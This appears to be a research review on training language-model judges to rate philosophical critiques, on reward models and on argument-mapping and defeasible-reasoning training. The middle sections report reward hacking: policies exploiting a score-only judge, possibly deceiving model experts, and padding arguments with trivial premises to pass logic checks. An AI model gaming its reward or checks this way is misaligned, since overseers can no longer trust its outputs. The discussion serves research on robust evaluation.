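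| Training on this split | Critiques in training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes | 343 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes | 262 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

After twelve passes through its training ratings, the model reproduced them almost perfectly. Its error on new critiques also fell, which suggests that it did more than memorise. The gain was large for only a few hundred ratings, so the model probably already had much of the relevant ability. The researchers reach a similar conclusion.

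### Style, content and the rewording test

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score.

This change alone doesn't show that the trained model became better at telling critiques apart, because the comparison leaves out good critiques and the model might just rate everything lower. But the ranking error also fell, which a uniform drop in ratings could not have caused, so the model must have improved at telling them apart.

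The trained model could still have done this by learning to distrust text that sounds like a language model. The researchers tested this with reworded critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage over the original model. This rules out memorisation of the training set's exact wording, but, as they acknowledge, some superficial cues could survive rewording. Possible cues include length and a tendency to raise the same generic objection to every position.

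The rewording test is less informative than it seems, because even before training, rewording hardly changed the model's ratings, yet the model often overrated worthless critiques. The exact wording was therefore probably not what misled it, and the trained model could have learned to use a different cue that also survives rewording. Pairs such as Critiques A and B would be a stronger test, because they share most of their style and differ in whether the objection works.

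The gap between 29% and 10% also calls for caution, because the dataset's creators had used judge models to help select the model-written critiques. They favoured some critiques that the best judges disagreed about and some that those judges rated highly. The worthless critiques were therefore more likely than usual to mislead a judge, although nobody had selected them to mislead this particular model.

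Results in Mandarin were mixed. On two of the five splits, three passes of training made the model worse at rating translated critiques. The longer run roughly halved the Mandarin error, but the researchers tried it on a split where the shorter run had already helped, so this result doesn't show that more training would fix the decline on the two splits where the model got worse.

### From a judge to a reward

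The researchers hope to turn such judges into reward models and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. LMCA supports a suitable task: one model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it using the rubric, with the rated critiques of the same position as examples. But the researchers had not trained a policy against their judge, and no later work seems to have done so. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for instance, uses part of LMCA to test its trained models, not to reward them.

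Ye and Benton (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI alignment research in one experiment, and the smaller Qwen3-8B to write short stories in another. Larger Claude models stood in for human experts, and copies of the models being trained served as cheaper judges.

Training directly on the expert's scores was the baseline. Training against an unmodified cheap judge achieved 39% of the baseline's gain for research plans and 8% for stories before the expert's scores began to fall. For research plans, repeatedly fine-tuning the judge on the expert's feedback about the policy's latest outputs achieved the full gain with a tenth as many expert assessments.

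Judges that learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments were much more robust than judges trained only on its scores. In the story experiment, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge trained on scores alone, and that judge's agreement with the expert fell rapidly.

This is a reason for caution about the LMCA judge, which learned only from numerical ratings. Experts already take 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and writing explanations would take them longer. Training on the expert's own scores took on the order of 100,000 assessments. A tenth of that, about 10,000, would take around 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, and LMCA has 2,140 ratings in all. The comparison is only approximate, since Ye and Benton used model experts, and a policy might learn to deceive those experts as well.

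### Training models to map arguments

Gregor Betz's Argunauts project rewards features of an argument's structure that a program can check, so it does not need expert ratings. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes the training as work in progress. The model reads an argumentative text and analyses it in one of four basic ways, mostly using Argdown, a simple notation for arguments.

| Task | What the model writes | Examples of checks |
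|---|---|---|
| Annotation | The original text, with claims and support relations marked | The text is unchanged, and every claim has its own label |
| Argument map | Claims and arguments, with the support and attack relations between them | The notation is valid |
| Informal reconstruction | Numbered premises and a conclusion | There is exactly one argument, with valid notes on which premises it uses |
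| Logical reconstruction | The same, with a logical formula for each statement | The formulas are well formed, the conclusion follows, and no premise is irrelevant |

Six harder tasks combine these analyses and require them to match. For example, every claim on a map must correspond to a marked passage in the text, and the two must show the same support relations. Another four tasks give the model one analysis and require it to produce the next, for a total of 14. The program makes about 40 pass-or-fail checks across the 14 tasks and gives a specific error message for each failure. About 40 further scores measure qualities such as short labels and maps with many connections.

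Betz used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable, without a separate reward model. He also turned mistakes into training examples. For example, if the model answers 56 and 65 when asked for 8 × 7, 56 is the better response to that question, but 65 is better when the instruction asks for an answer with the digits mixed up. The second pair identifies the error in 65. When every answer fails, the model uses the error messages to write feedback and revise its work, and the results provide more pairs.

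An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for up to 128 rounds of 512 exercises. At first it could do neither informal nor logical reconstruction, but it began to succeed at the former after about 4 rounds and the latter after about 20. Matching maps to annotations took about 40 rounds and worked less well. The model never learned some of the harder combinations, such as annotating a text and giving a matching logical reconstruction.

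The gains did not carry over well to ordinary conversation. Betz gave the model a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, with figures such as a 34% fall in reports of assault and battery. The model first replied that there was no argument to map. When he later asked for a reconstruction, it used three premises about bullying and belonging to conclude that uniforms deter crime, and left out all the crime figures. The test covers a single conversation with a compressed version of the model.

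### What a well-formed map guarantees

A map that passes the checks has readable notation, and in the combined tasks its parts match the other analyses. In terms of integrative complexity, it contains more than a list of perspectives because it also records connections between points. A program can confirm that the model has drawn a connection between two claims, but not that one supports the other. Rewarding maps for many connections could even encourage a model to add spurious ones.

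Logical reconstruction has a stricter check, since the conclusion must follow from the premises, but a model can make almost any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". Betz's example includes a premise close to this. The source text claims that political fundraising groups are reshaping elections and that this increases the power of wealthy interests. The reconstruction links these claims by adding the premise that if such groups reshape elections and increase their donors' power, the power of wealthy interests is growing.

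This can be useful because it exposes hidden assumptions, which a reader can then challenge. But like Lean, the program does not check whether an added premise is plausible or whether each formula matches the sentence beside it.

### Arguments that new information can defeat

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond deductive logic by training a model on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can defeat a conclusion and further information can restore it.

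Suppose someone argues for closing the main street because this would reduce accidents. Someone else objects that ambulances need the street, and a third person replies that barriers can open for ambulances. In the system used for most of ArgGYM's tasks, a program first accepts arguments that nothing defeats, then rejects the arguments that these defeat, and then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. Here it accepts the reply about barriers, rejects the objection about ambulances, and accepts the argument for closure. Without the reply, it would accept the objection and reject the argument for closure.

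ArgGYM has 12 kinds of task, which mostly use symbols instead of everyday sentences. The model earns a reward of 1 for a completely correct answer and can earn partial credit on four of the tasks. After GRPO training, Qwen3.5-4B solved 53.3% of new problems, up from 20.4%. Success rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that ask the model to change a set of arguments so that a chosen claim wins or loses. It rose only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that mostly ask the model to analyse the existing arguments and work out which claims stand.

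Some of the improvement carried over to tests in ordinary language, with gains of 1 to 2 points on three sets of problems about exceptions and conflicting rules. Belief-R tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence requires it, and the model almost never did so before or after training. The study covers one model and one training run.

Someone must also specify which arguments are stronger, such as whether a benefit to pedestrians outweighs a loss to shopkeepers. The program then works out the consequences. It checks whether a model has applied these priorities correctly, but not whether they are reasonable.

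Structural checks would miss the difference between the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The argument is valid, so a check of its logic would accept it. Maps of Critique A and Critique B would show attacks on different premises, and both maps could be well formed. Yet Cooper rated Critique A 0 and Critique B 1, because only Critique B correctly identifies which premise contains the moral claim.
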